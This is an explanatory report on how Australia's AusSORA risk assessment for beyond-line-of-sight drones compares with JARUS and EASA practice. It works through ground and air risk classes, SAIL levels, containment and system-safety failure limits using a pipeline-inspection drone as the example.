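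CASA's extra band lowers the pipeline drone's class over remote desert from 4 to 3 if the operator uses population figures. But JARUS also offers written descriptions for places without good figures, and these put remote deserts and mountains in the same row as controlled ground, where the drone would be class 2. CASA's band is stricter than that description, which makes sense because there may still be people in an unfenced desert. CASA is also stricter about crowds, giving the smallest drones class 8 over an assembly, where JARUS gives them class 7.

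Multirotors tend to fall more steeply than aeroplanes and slide less, so their critical area is smaller than their width suggests. JARUS published separate tables that give multirotors a lower class if they accept a lower population limit, but CASA decided that the method and results "do not align with CASA's regulatory settings" and wrote its own version. In CASA's version, a multirotor up to 6 m wide and no faster than 35 m/s gets the class of a 3 m aircraft if the population density is under half the usual limit. A 6 m multirotor could inspect the pipeline at class 4 if there were fewer than 25 people per square kilometre, while the fixed-wing drone would start at class 5.

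CASA lowers the ground risk class by one point for any flight within the pilot's sight, unless the class is already 1 or the flight is over controlled ground. JARUS removed this deduction from its table in version 2.5 and made observation of the ground a safety measure that the operator has to claim. CASA's rule is simpler, but it assumes a tenfold reduction in risk for every eligible flight, even when the pilot can see the drone but not the people behind a row of trees.

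CASA also no longer accepts low kinetic energy as a reason to use a smaller aircraft's column, although SORA 2.0 allowed this. The columns depend on how much ground an aircraft sweeps when it hits, which can be a large area for a light aircraft with long wings, even if the impact energy is low. Some operators could therefore move to a higher SAIL when they renew. CASA says it will give them time to adapt.

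### Scoring the pipeline flight

As in CASA's self-authorisation trial, the operator first draws the planned flight area with a margin and a buffer around it. If the pilot cannot bring a straying drone back from the margin, it should come down in the buffer, which SORA calls the ground risk buffer. Under the simplest rule, a flight at 120 m needs a buffer at least 120 m wide on each side. The most densely populated part determines the class for the whole area. SORA assesses the land beyond the buffer in a later step.

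The drone's 6 m wingspan puts it in the 8 m column. Its top speed of 30 m/s would fit the 3 m column, but CASA uses the higher class when size and speed point to different columns. Top speed means the fastest the pilot can command, so promising to fly slowly does not change the column. Small farms count as "lightly populated", with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, so the drone is class 5.

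The formula gives the same answer. With a critical area of 97 m² and 50 people per square kilometre, the raw score is 4.7, which rounds up to 5. That critical area includes a 40% reduction for obstacles, which may be too generous over open paddocks, where little would stop a sliding aircraft. Without the reduction, the critical area would be 161 m² and the score 4.9, which is still class 5. Class 5 allows the operator to lose control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours.

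A smaller critical area can sometimes justify using a lower column. In EASA's example, a 3.4 m drone with a calculated critical area of 62 m² can use the 3 m column because that column's limit is 65 m². The pipeline drone exceeds that limit, but a version with a top speed just under 22 m/s would meet it and start at class 4. CASA also considers such claims, but it wants evidence that follows Annex F and asks applicants to request a meeting before applying.

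The formula leaves out the slide for aircraft up to 1 m across and includes it for anything larger. The Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained to EASA that the online calculator gave noticeably different areas for drones of 1.00 m and 1.01 m.

### Claiming that fewer people are at risk

The operator can lower the class by showing that fewer people are exposed than the population band implies. CASA deducts one point for a reduction of about 90%, two for 99% and three for 99.9%, if the claim is robust enough. Robustness combines integrity (how much safety a measure provides) with assurance (how well the operator has proved it). The weaker of the two sets the overall level, so a measure that would work very well but rests on the operator's word has low robustness.

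For the pipeline drone, a low-robustness claim that about 90% of the residents will be absent reduces class 5 to class 4. To make it, the operator needs three things:

- a ground risk buffer at least as wide as the drone's flying height
- an analysis of land use and of the time or day of the flight, or population data for that time, showing that about nine in ten people will be away
- a declaration that the reduction is real

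CASA does not require the operator to submit proof at this level. JARUS expects an applicant to have gathered any necessary evidence before making such a declaration, and the authority can ask to see it. However, CASA notes that supporting evidence for the buffer "may or may not be available".

This light requirement allows a tenfold increase in how often the operator can lose control, from once in 10,000 hours at class 5 to once in 1,000 at class 4. The claim is also hard to believe for farms where people live and work. If a square kilometre has 30 residents, at least 27 have to be away or under adequate shelter, and in daytime many of them may be out in the fields. The claim would be stronger for holiday properties on a winter weekday. JARUS is stricter. It gives credit for restricting the time or place of a flight only if the claim has medium robustness, which means supporting evidence,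 so the same declaration would leave the drone at class 5 under the original SORA.

This operator will find it harder to claim that people are sheltered. CASA accepts that drones of up to 25 kg will rarely penetrate a building, and at low robustness it accepts a declaration saying so. An operator of a heavier drone has to support the claim, for instance with tests, analysis or simulation. For two points, CASA also has to accept the maps and data used to estimate the population, and for three it generally expects real-time data on where people are.

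The other way to lower the class is to make the impact less harmful, usually with a parachute. A medium-robustness system lowers the class by one point and a high-robustness system by two. An emergency response plan no longer lowers it. CASA's 2024 instruction took a point off for a highly robust plan and added one if the plan was missing or weak, whereas AusSORA requires a plan from every applicant.

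Type certification would have required none of these population estimates, and the operator would not have needed to predict where the farmers would be.

### Problems with population maps

An error in the population map can put a flight in the wrong ground risk class. JARUS recommends map cells of about 200 m for flights up to 500 feet, 1 km up to 2,500 feet and 2 km up to 5,000 feet, and CASA uses the same sizes. The cell size depends on how far a failing drone may travel sideways, according to *SORA population density calculations*, a guide from the software company Dronedesk. In Annex F, this area is a circle whose radius is the height divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, so the pipeline drone, flying at 120 m, could come down anywhere within about 208 m.

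Australia's public census grid has 1 km cells, each about seven times the area of that circle. CASA still uses it as the baseline, but tells applicants to check it against what they know of the place, because a large cell can average out a cluster of people. Suppose 40 people live in a hamlet in one corner of an otherwise empty cell. The grid shows 40 people per square kilometre, which puts the drone in class 5. If the hamlet fits within a single 200 m cell, the density there is 1,000 people per square kilometre, and the drone is class 7 when it flies over them.

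Census data also records where people live, which may not be where they are when the drone passes. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2022) compared risk estimates for Seoul based on residents with estimates based on the people present. The two sets of estimates produced different no-fly areas. In the daytime, the areas based on people present clustered around commercial and business districts.

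Roads cause a similar problem in the countryside. Suppose a highway carries 600 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h across a cell with no residents. About six vehicles are on that kilometre of road at any moment, carrying perhaps nine people. Nine people per square kilometre is "lightly populated", which makes the pipeline drone class 5, but the cell looks isolated on the map, which would make it class 3. A car gives its occupants some protection, although a 60 kg aircraft could also cause a crash without hitting anyone.

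An event that doesn't appear in census data can change the result even more. A country show with more than 500 people on one hectare exceeds 50,000 people per square kilometre, which is SORA's threshold for an assembly. Under SORA, a 6 m drone cannot fly over an assembly.

When the population figure and the written description of an area disagree, CASA generally goes by the description. This lets an assessor correct a census cell that is plainly wrong, such as one that misses a new housing estate. But the descriptions mostly concern land and buildings, and none of them mentions traffic. A mine camp with hundreds of workers could match the description of a remote desert if the assessor looked only at the landscape. Two assessors are also more likely to disagree about a description than about a number. CASA makes an exception for the multirotor table, where it relies mainly on the figures.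 JARUS treats the descriptions as a fallback for missing or inaccurate data, or for authorities that prefer them. It also lets an applicant correct a faulty map with satellite images, site visits or local knowledge.

Finer maps have the opposite problem, according to Cernan, Denele and Markert, who wrote about SORA 2.5 for the consultancy Egis. One house with four residents gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre in a 1 km cell, but 100 in a 200 m cell. Because the most densely populated cell determines the class, one farmhouse can move a whole route up a band. In their example, a house with five residents put an area that SORA describes as "lightly populated" into the next band. A drone in the 3 m column then needed SAIL IV, whereas SORA 2.0 would have required SAIL III.

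One proposal is to average each of the highest-scoring cells with its eight neighbours and lower the class by one if the average falls into a lower band. The step would be optional because averaging can also raise the score of a cell next to a town.

Cernan and colleagues are right that the peak overstates the average risk of the flight. At 30 m/s, the pipeline drone crosses a 200 m cell in about seven seconds. But the people in the farmhouse bear the risk each time the drone passes. Cernan and colleagues also note that, according to Annex F, averaging along a route is better suited to crewed aviation, where passengers are exposed throughout the flight.

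Annex F partly answers their criticism by matching the cell size to the area where the drone could fall, which is a reason to count the farmhouse at its local density. Cernan and colleagues reply that the annex acknowledges the effect of map resolution but gives operators no correction they can apply directly. JARUS allows smoothing when a map is finer than recommended, but a 200 m map is already the recommended size for low flights. In Australia, the 1 km grid and the preference for written descriptions largely remove the problem. The lone farmhouse would not push the pipeline drone above class 5 there, but neither would the hamlet unless the operator or CASA noticed it.

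## Setting the assurance level and the containment requirement

The pipeline drone has a ground risk class of 5, or 4 if the operator declares that nine in ten residents will be away. The operator next scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two scores together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). CASA then looks at the land outside the assessed area, in case the drone flies out of it.

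### Air risk classes

An air risk class is a letter from a to d that describes how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft in a given airspace. JARUS reserves class a for "atypical" airspace, where crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding them. Restricted zones and the air right beside obstacles can qualify. Classes b, c and d cover low, medium and high encounter rates.

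If the aviation authority has not published a map of the classes, the operator follows a decision tree that sorts airspace into 12 categories, based on height, air traffic control, nearby aerodromes and whether the land below is urban or rural. The pipeline drone is in class b because it flies at 120 m, below the tree's 500-foot (152 m) threshold, in uncontrolled airspace over farmland.

An airfield near the route would change this. The glossary of JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (2024) defines an airport's surroundings as extending 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) if it has a control tower, and 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) if it has neither a tower nor a published instrument procedure. A country airstrip 3 km from the pipeline would therefore normally put that part of the route in class c.

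The operator can try to lower the class with strategic measures, which are arrangements made before the flight. It might route the drone around the airstrip or fly only when the airstrip is closed. Airspace rules that keep other traffic away can also count. If the pilot can see the drone and the surrounding sky, the class drops by one, but never to class a.

SORA has numerical targets for mid-air collisions, as it does for deaths on the ground. EASA gives them as fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. But the air risk class is a judgement about typical airspace, with no formula like the one for ground risk. In slides on version 2.5, EASA (2023) noted that the ground risk method had become quantitative, while the air risk annexes had not changed "due to lack of time". JARUS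 warns that local traffic can differ greatly from the typical case, and an authority can raise the class if it does.

### Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

The operator must manage any remaining collision risk during the flight. Within visual line of sight, the pilot can do this by watching the sky. A BVLOS operator in class b, c or d needs a detect-and-avoid system, which must detect the other aircraft, choose a response, send the command, carry out the manoeuvre and check that it worked.

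JARUS sets stricter equipment requirements as the class rises. In class b, the equipment must help the pilot notice traffic but may be built to lower standards than ordinary aviation equipment. Class c requires systems like those already used in aviation. For routine flights in class d, JARUS expects authorities to require compliance with recognised detect-and-avoid standards.

Below 500 feet in class b, JARUS expects the drone to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. This is less convincing over farms, because crop sprayers work just above the ground. There is also little time to react. JARUS assumes that a human observer can spot traffic no more than 3.7 km away, and a sprayer at 60 m/s and the pipeline drone at 30 m/s would close that distance head-on in about 41 seconds.

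*Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the equipment available for detecting other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, most of which relied on ADS-B. With ADS-B, a crewed aircraft broadcasts its GPS position at least once a second and the drone's operator receives it. Other equipment can detect aircraft that do not broadcast, but the people GAO interviewed described problems with all of it.

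| Equipment | Aircraft it can detect | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Those broadcasting their position | Hills block signals; GPS can suffer jamming or false signals |
| Cameras | Any in view | Clouds; difficulty telling aircraft from birds |
| Microphones | Any they can hear | Wind and road noise |
| Ground radar | Any within range | Short range; hard to move along a route |

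General aviation groups told GAO that the safest arrangement was ADS-B plus a second sensor. One drone company objected that the added weight would make a collision more dangerous. That objection matters more for small delivery drones than for a 60 kg drone, where a camera would add little to the total weight.

### The American right-of-way proposal

Small American drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, a BVLOS drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening public comment, lists them:

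- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative
- the encounter is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the encounter is over the most densely populated category of land

The drone would have to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace or over areas in the densest population category. Elsewhere, including over open country, a glider without a transmitter would have to yield to the drone, and the glider pilot would be responsible for avoiding a small aircraft that is hard to see.

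More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Critics told the FAA that the rules would confuse pilots by changing from place to place, and that requiring crewed aircraft to yield raised serious practical problems. Others argued against the detection requirement because they considered the equipment too expensive and its safety value unproven. Many commenters supported wider use of position broadcasting, and some wanted to require it at low altitude. A smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the cost of sharing the airspace.

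The FAA considered requiring ADS-B for crewed flights below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost. Its alternative depends on a cheap portable transmitter that would let pilots keep their right of way, but it was not clear that a suitable one existed. The FAA's notice asked the public which devices were already available and how soon others could reach the market. The FAA had already written standards for a simpler beacon, but GAO reported that no manufacturer had produced one. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the aircraft's structure and where and how the device was placed in the cockpit could weaken the signal.

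Some police and military aircraft may also turn off their transmitters during sensitive missions. The FAA raised this problem with GAO when discussing a 2022 advisory committee's recommendation that non-broadcasting aircraft yield to drones. The four exceptions reduce the problem but do not solve it for a police helicopter over farmland.

GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities working by about 2035. ADS-B cannot provide this because the FAA generally bars drones from transmitting on it, partly to keep large numbers of them from saturating the frequencies. The FAA's roadmap covers detect-and-avoid work from 2024 to 2030, but GAO found no milestones in it after 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and waivers instead. GAO recommended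 that the agency set out roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. In October 2026 the FAA awarded $12 million for research that includes detect-and-avoid systems, according to *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026).

### Combining the scores into a SAIL

AusSORA uses JARUS's matrix to combine the final ground risk class with the air risk class that remains after strategic measures.

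| Air risk class | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 | Ground class above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Certified category |
| Class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI | Certified category |
| Class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI | Certified category |
| Class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | Certified category |

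For ground risk classes of 2 and above, the matrix gives the SAIL as the higher of two values: the ground risk class minus one, and a minimum of I, II, IV or VI set by the air risk class.

In air risk class b, the pipeline drone is SAIL IV at ground risk class 5 and SAIL III at class 4. Moving to air risk class a would remove the need for detect-and-avoid equipment but leave the SAIL unchanged. If the airstrip in the earlier example put the flight in air risk class c, the SAIL would be at least IV. The operator would then gain nothing from declaring that most residents were away unless it could also lower the air risk.

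CAA Norway's online calculator, *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, matches JARUS on both pipeline results. For ground risk class 2 or lower in air risk class b, the calculator gives SAIL I, while JARUS gives SAIL II. An Australian applicant should use the JARUS level.

Each SAIL has an assumed maximum rate at which the operator will lose control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper on the containment rules, gives this rate as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL per flight hour. It falls tenfold with each level, from once in 10 hours at SAIL I to once in a million hours at SAIL VI. The SAIL IV rate, once in 10,000 hours, matches the limit already calculated for ground risk class 5.

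The operator does not have to demonstrate this rate directly. That would hardly be possible with a single drone, since at 500 flight hours a year the pipeline drone would need 20 years to reach 10,000 hours. CASA instead assumes that an operator who meets SORA's operational safety objectives will lose control no more often than the SAIL allows. JARUS describes the objectives as the collected experience of many experts. That is a reasonable basis for choosing them, but it does not establish that meeting them produces a particular failure rate.

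### How the burden moves to the aircraft

CASA's matrix sets the robustness required for each of SORA's 17 objectives, and JARUS identifies who normally supplies the evidence. In the table below, L, M and H mean low, medium and high robustness, and a dash means the applicant need not show compliance. "Operator" includes training organisations, and "both" means the operator and the designer.

| No. | Objective | Evidence from | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
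|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competent operator | Operator | – | L | M | H | H | H |
| 9 | Trained and current crew | Operator | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 13 | Adequate external services | Operator | L | L | M | H | H | H |
| 16 | Crew coordination | Operator | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 17 | Crew fit to operate | Operator | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 3 | Competent maintenance | Both | L | L | M | M | H | H |
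| 6 | Suitable control link | Both | – | L | L | M | H | H |
| 7 | Aircraft in the right configuration | Both | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 8 | Sound operating procedures | Both | L | M | H | H | H | H |
| 20 | Suitable pilot interface | Both | – | L | L | M | M | H |
| 23 | Defined environmental limits | Both | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 2 | Competent manufacturer | Designer | – | – | L | M | H | H |
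| 4 | Airworthiness design standard | Designer | – | – | – | L | M | H |
| 5 | System safety and reliability | Designer | – | – | L | M | H | H |
| 18 | Automatic protection of flight limits | Designer | – | – | L | M | H | H |
| 19 | Safe recovery from human error | Designer | – | – | L | M | M | H |
| 24 | Design for adverse conditions | Designer | – | – | M | M | H | H |

The six objectives that depend on the designer alone do not apply at SAIL I or II. At these levels, CASA generally relies on the organisation, its procedures and the pilot's competence, and does not assess the aircraft's technical systems. It makes an exception when the operator claims a lower ground risk class for equipment such as a parachute, because the claim depends on the equipment working. JARUS has extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience.

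Five of the six designer objectives apply at SAIL III, and all of them apply at SAIL IV. An operator that bought its drone will probably need the manufacturer's help, because it cannot easily produce evidence about how someone else designed the flight controls. The operator is still responsible for showing CASA that the drone meets every objective.

Nine of the 17 requirements are stricter at SAIL IV than at SAIL III. For the pipeline operator, the declaration that residents are absent therefore means the manufacturer has to prove less about system safety and no longer has to meet a design standard. Under type certification, the designer would have to prove the design to the same standard whether or not residents were at home.

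### Containing a drone that escapes

The SAIL reflects only the people inside the assessed area, which ends at the outer edge of the ground risk buffer. A drone that flies beyond the buffer could reach a town that the operator did not include in the assessment. In SORA, the adjacent area is the land where such a drone might crash. Containment measures, such as a flight termination system, are meant to stop the drone before it gets there.

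SORA assumes that one in ten losses of control ends over the adjacent area. At SAIL III, this would happen once in 10,000 flight hours, a rate that would meet the safety target over land of ground risk class 5 without further measures. More densely populated surroundings require stronger containment. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) reports that, for low-robustness containment, JARUS assumes a one-in-1,000 chance that the drone leaves its operational volume (the planned area and margin) and a one-in-ten chance that flight termination then fails. Together, these give a one-in-10,000 chance of a prolonged escape.

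CASA works out the containment requirement itself and tells the applicant about any extra controls before estimating the fee. Its method has six steps:

1. Find the drone's maximum range. If the manufacturer does not publish one, CASA can multiply a cruise speed, such as 75% of top speed, by the usual endurance. The pipeline drone would have a range of 50 km if it could stay up for 37 minutes.
2. Draw a circle of that radius around each take-off point. If the operator has not identified any, measure from the edge of the planned flight area.
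3. Give each population cell in the adjacent area a weight that falls with distance from take-off, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each cell's population density by its weight and add the results.
5. Look up the ground risk class for that density, and subtract points for any mitigations that apply.
6. Compare the class with the SAIL to decide whether the drone needs containment of low, medium or high robustness, or no additional measures.

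### An error in CASA's formula

CASA's description of the third step conflicts with its printed formula. According to the description, the weights follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is half the maximum range. But the formula places half the range in a covariance matrix, where the diagonal entries are variances, or squares of standard deviations. If s is the distance from take-off and R is the maximum range, the two versions are:

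description: weight proportional to exp(−2s² / R²)

printed formula: weight proportional to exp(−s² / R)

The difference is large for a 50 km range:

| Version | Standard deviation | Weight of a cell 20 km away, relative to one at the take-off point |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 25 km | 73% |
| Printed formula, in kilometres | 5 km | 0.03% |
| Printed formula, in metres | 158 m | Effectively zero |

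The printed formula cannot be right, because its result changes with the unit of distance. The description does not have this problem.

Suppose a city of 200,000 people covers 100 km², centred 20 km from the take-off point, and the rest of the circle has 20 people per square kilometre. The description gives a weighted density of about 62 people per square kilometre, which puts the pipeline drone in class 6. The printed formula, in kilometres, gives a density of about 22, which puts it in class 5. The error can also raise the density. A village of 2,000 people in a single cell 3 km from take-off adds about 11 people per square kilometre under the printed formula but 0.6 under the description.

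If CASA's software uses the printed formula, some flights could receive a containment requirement that is too weak and others one that is too strict. AusSORA does not make clear which version the software uses. Applicants may build their own tools, although CASA will still check the result independently. Those who build their own should set the variance to R²/4 and ask CASA to confirm that value.

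Even the corrected formula has a weakness when applied to pipeline work, because it centres the risk on the take-off point. An inspection drone might lose control 30 km along the line, beside a town that the formula gives a lower weight because it is far from the launch site. CASA acknowledged that other distributions might be more realistic but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the complexity.

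### Containment in Europe

JARUS's standard method, which EASA adopted, covers a much smaller area. The area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the pipeline drone, this is 5.4 km from the edge of the operational volume, so the city 20 km away would not count. The operator takes a simple average of the population density in the adjacent area and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 km.

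For a drone in the 8 m column at SAIL III, low-robustness containment is enough if the adjacent area averages below 500 people per square kilometre and no crowd within 1 km exceeds about 40,000. Otherwise, medium robustness is needed, up to an average of 5,000 people per square kilometre. Above that density, the flight cannot take place in the specific category. At SAIL IV, low robustness is enough up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. An operator who lowered the SAIL from IV to III by claiming residents were away could therefore face a stricter containment requirement next to a large town.

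Medium or high containment also requires the operator to calculate the buffer more accurately. If the buffer grows and covers more people, the operator has to score the ground risk again.

JARUS acknowledges that its standard method can overestimate the risk. It allows a more detailed calculation but recommends it only in limited cases because of the work involved. CASA uses an adapted version of that calculation for every application and does the work itself, so applicants don't have to.

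Europe also treats containment as a matter of aircraft design, under Light-UAS.2511 in EASA's airworthiness requirements for medium-risk light drones. Where the surroundings are much riskier than the operating area, the designer must show that no single failure would carry the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. CASA's calculation instead determines how robust containment must be at a particular site.

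EASA published comments on a proposed way to meet this requirement. The aerospace manufacturer Safran noted that the relevant part of the paragraph applied at SAIL III and IV, but argued that the proposal seemed to suit SAIL II, where operational rules provide containment and the assumed loss-of-control rate is once in 100 hours. Another comment urged EASA to let operators declare to their national authority that a flight termination system complied, and to review the design only if that authority wanted it to.

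## Designing the aircraft for system safety

From SAIL III upwards, the pipeline operator has to show that the drone itself is unlikely to fail in a dangerous way. In SORA, this requirement is operational safety objective 5 (OSO #05). The analysis resembles the one engineers carry out for an airliner, but the limits are much looser and the operator has to prove less.

### The rule for crewed aircraft

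For large aeroplanes, the requirement is section 25.1309 of both the American and the European codes. Engineers go through each system's functions and list its failure conditions. A failure condition is the loss or malfunction of a function, such as braking or displaying airspeed, whatever the cause. They class each failure condition by its effects, and the class determines how often it may occur.

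| Class | Typical effect on an airliner | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries on board | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious injury or death for a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

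There is also a rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. This rule protects against mistakes in the reliability figures. If a manufacturer wrongly believes that a valve will jam only once in ten billion hours, an independent backup should still save the aeroplane.

The limit of one in a billion comes from accident records and a rough division. When regulators set it, airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally among them:

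1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The regulators acknowledge in their guidance that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. Using this figure lets an engineer check one system without waiting for the results from all the others.

Light aeroplanes have more accidents than large ones, so the FAA's guidance for them starts from one fatal accident in 10,000 hours. It again attributes a tenth of these accidents to systems but assumes only ten catastrophic conditions, so the limit for each condition is once in a million hours. The FAA last changed its rules for large aeroplanes in August 2024, when it standardised the criteria for these safety assessments, according to the trade association GAMA.

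### What OSO #05 requires in Australia

CASA published the final version of its AusSORA circular in April 2026, but the detail on OSO #05 is in a draft annex from the same month, CASA's *Guidance for compliance with airworthiness operational safety objectives* (2026).

CASA consulted on the draft until 5 May. On 30 June it said in its summary of the responses, *Guidance on airworthiness related operational safety objectives* (2026), that the annex would proceed with "targeted refinements", alongside guidance on more of the airworthiness objectives. It gave no revised figures or publication date, so the limits in the April draft could still change.

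| Robustness | What the design must achieve | Analysis behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SAIL III) | A probable failure of the drone, or of an external system it relies on, creates no more than an acceptable hazard | Functional hazard assessment; design and installation appraisal |
| Medium (SAIL IV) | As above, with controlled development of software and complex electronics whose errors could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition | As above, plus a system safety assessment and evidence about the software and electronics |
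| High (SAIL V and VI) | As above, with the development controls extended to hazardous failure conditions and no catastrophic failure condition from a single failure | As for medium, with CASA validating the work |

SORA's guidance describes a probable failure as one that designers expect to happen at least once in the life of each drone. External systems include satellite navigation, so a designer has to consider what the drone will do if it loses the signal.

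A functional hazard assessment starts with the aircraft's functions, such as staying in the air, holding a course and responding to the pilot's commands. For each function, the designer considers total loss, partial loss, poor performance, wrong data and unintended behaviour, then describes the effect in each phase of flight and assigns a severity class. CASA uses the same class names as the airliner rule but defines them for drones. A failure condition is catastrophic if the aircraft is lost "with potential for fatalities on the ground" or the crew cannot maintain control. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins or overloads the crew, and a major one has a significant but smaller effect.

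The design and installation appraisal is a reasoned explanation of why the hazards are acceptable. It covers how the systems connect, which parts have backups and whether the installation could defeat those backups. For a simple system, an experienced engineer should be able to follow the argument without calculations.

A system safety assessment tests that argument more thoroughly. In a fault tree, the engineer starts with an outcome, such as a crash, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component's possible failures and traces their consequences. A common cause analysis looks for anything that could disable several supposedly independent parts at once, such as, in CASA's example, a power supply shared by duplicate flight controls.

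### Severity and likelihood

CASA tells designers to class a failure condition by its consequences, regardless of how likely it is. A backup makes the total loss of a function less likely but no less serious, so it doesn't lower the class. But a feature that puts the drone into a safe state after a failure can lower it. CASA gives the example of a drone that loses all its control links and flies itself to a safe landing place. The crew's workload rises greatly, but the drone remains under control, so the condition is classed as major.

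CASA's sample assessment breaks this rule in one place. It describes a drone with eight lift motors and classes the failure of all eight during take-off as catastrophic. A total loss of electrical power to the same motors would also destroy the aircraft and could kill people below, but the sample classes it as major and cites redundancy as a reason it is unlikely. At SAIL IV, this mistake would make the permitted failure rate 100 times higher. CASA should correct it before publishing the final version, because designers will probably copy the sample.

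### How often a drone may fail

The draft gives a limit for each class and SAIL. Each failure condition has to be rarer than the figure shown, per flight hour.

| SAIL | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| III | No limit | No limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| IV | No limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
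| V | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| VI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

CASA's table also assigns development assurance levels, which determine how carefully engineers must develop the software and electronics behind each function.

CASA describes catastrophic failure conditions as "extremely improbable" at every SAIL. Regulators use the same phrase for airliners, but at SAIL III it covers much more likely failures. If the pipeline drone flies 500 hours a year for ten years, a failure condition at the SAIL III limit has about a 40% chance of occurring at least once.

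CASA derives the limits from SORA's target of one death per million flight hours. At SAIL VI, SORA assumes that every loss of control kills someone, so the operator may lose control only once per million hours. CASA assumes about ten catastrophic failure conditions and allows each a tenth of that rate, or one per 10 million hours. At each lower SAIL, a loss of control is ten times less likely to kill someone, so CASA makes the catastrophic limit ten times looser. The limits for hazardous conditions are ten times looser than the catastrophic limits at the same SAIL.

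EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01* contains a similar calculation, but it also assumes that technical failures cause 10% of losses of control and reserves the rest of the allowance for pilots, procedures and other operational causes. Its limit at SAIL VI is therefore ten times stricter.

| Step | Airliner | Light single-engine aeroplane | EASA, SAIL VI | CASA, SAIL VI |
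|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of accidents or losses of control, per hour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Share allotted to system failures | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Catastrophic failure conditions assumed | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit for each | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

CASA acknowledges that pilot mishandling can also cause a loss of control and that OSO #05 covers only technical failures, but its calculation assigns the whole allowance to technical failures. A drone with ten catastrophic conditions, each just under the limit, would have almost none of the allowance left for human error.

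EASA's 10% figure for the share of losses of control caused by systems may be too low for drones, which depend more on automation and less on their pilots. EASA accepts this possibility but says no data supports a different figure. If the share were half, the limit at SAIL VI would be one in 20 million hours, which is twice as strict as CASA's figure but five times looser than EASA's.

CASA also checked its SAIL VI limit against those for crewed aircraft. It considers two FAA classes of light aeroplane the closest matches, and their limits are one catastrophic failure per million hours and one per 10 million hours. The FAA also uses one per 10 million hours for the lowest level of powered-lift aircraft, a group that includes electric air taxis.

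These comparisons are less reassuring than they look, because the limits for crewed aircraft mainly protect the people on board. EASA cites a JARUS paper that found deaths on the ground were about 100 times rarer than fatal accidents in crewed aviation. SORA assumes that a SAIL VI drone kills someone on the ground every time the operator loses control. On these figures, a drone with the same failure rate as the light aeroplane would be much more dangerous to people on the ground.

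### A hazard assessment for the pipeline drone

Suppose the pipeline drone has one engine, one airspeed sensor and one radio link. Its autopilot flies it home by satellite navigation if the link drops. A short assessment under CASA's draft might look like this:

| Failure condition in cruise | Class | SAIL III limit | SAIL IV limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control link lost; the drone flies home | Major | None | 1 in 1,000 |
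| Control link lost; the drone cannot fly home | Catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wrong airspeed data; the autopilot notices | Major | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong airspeed data; the autopilot believes it | Catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engine stops; the drone glides down under control | Hazardous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engine stops; the flight controls lose power | Catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

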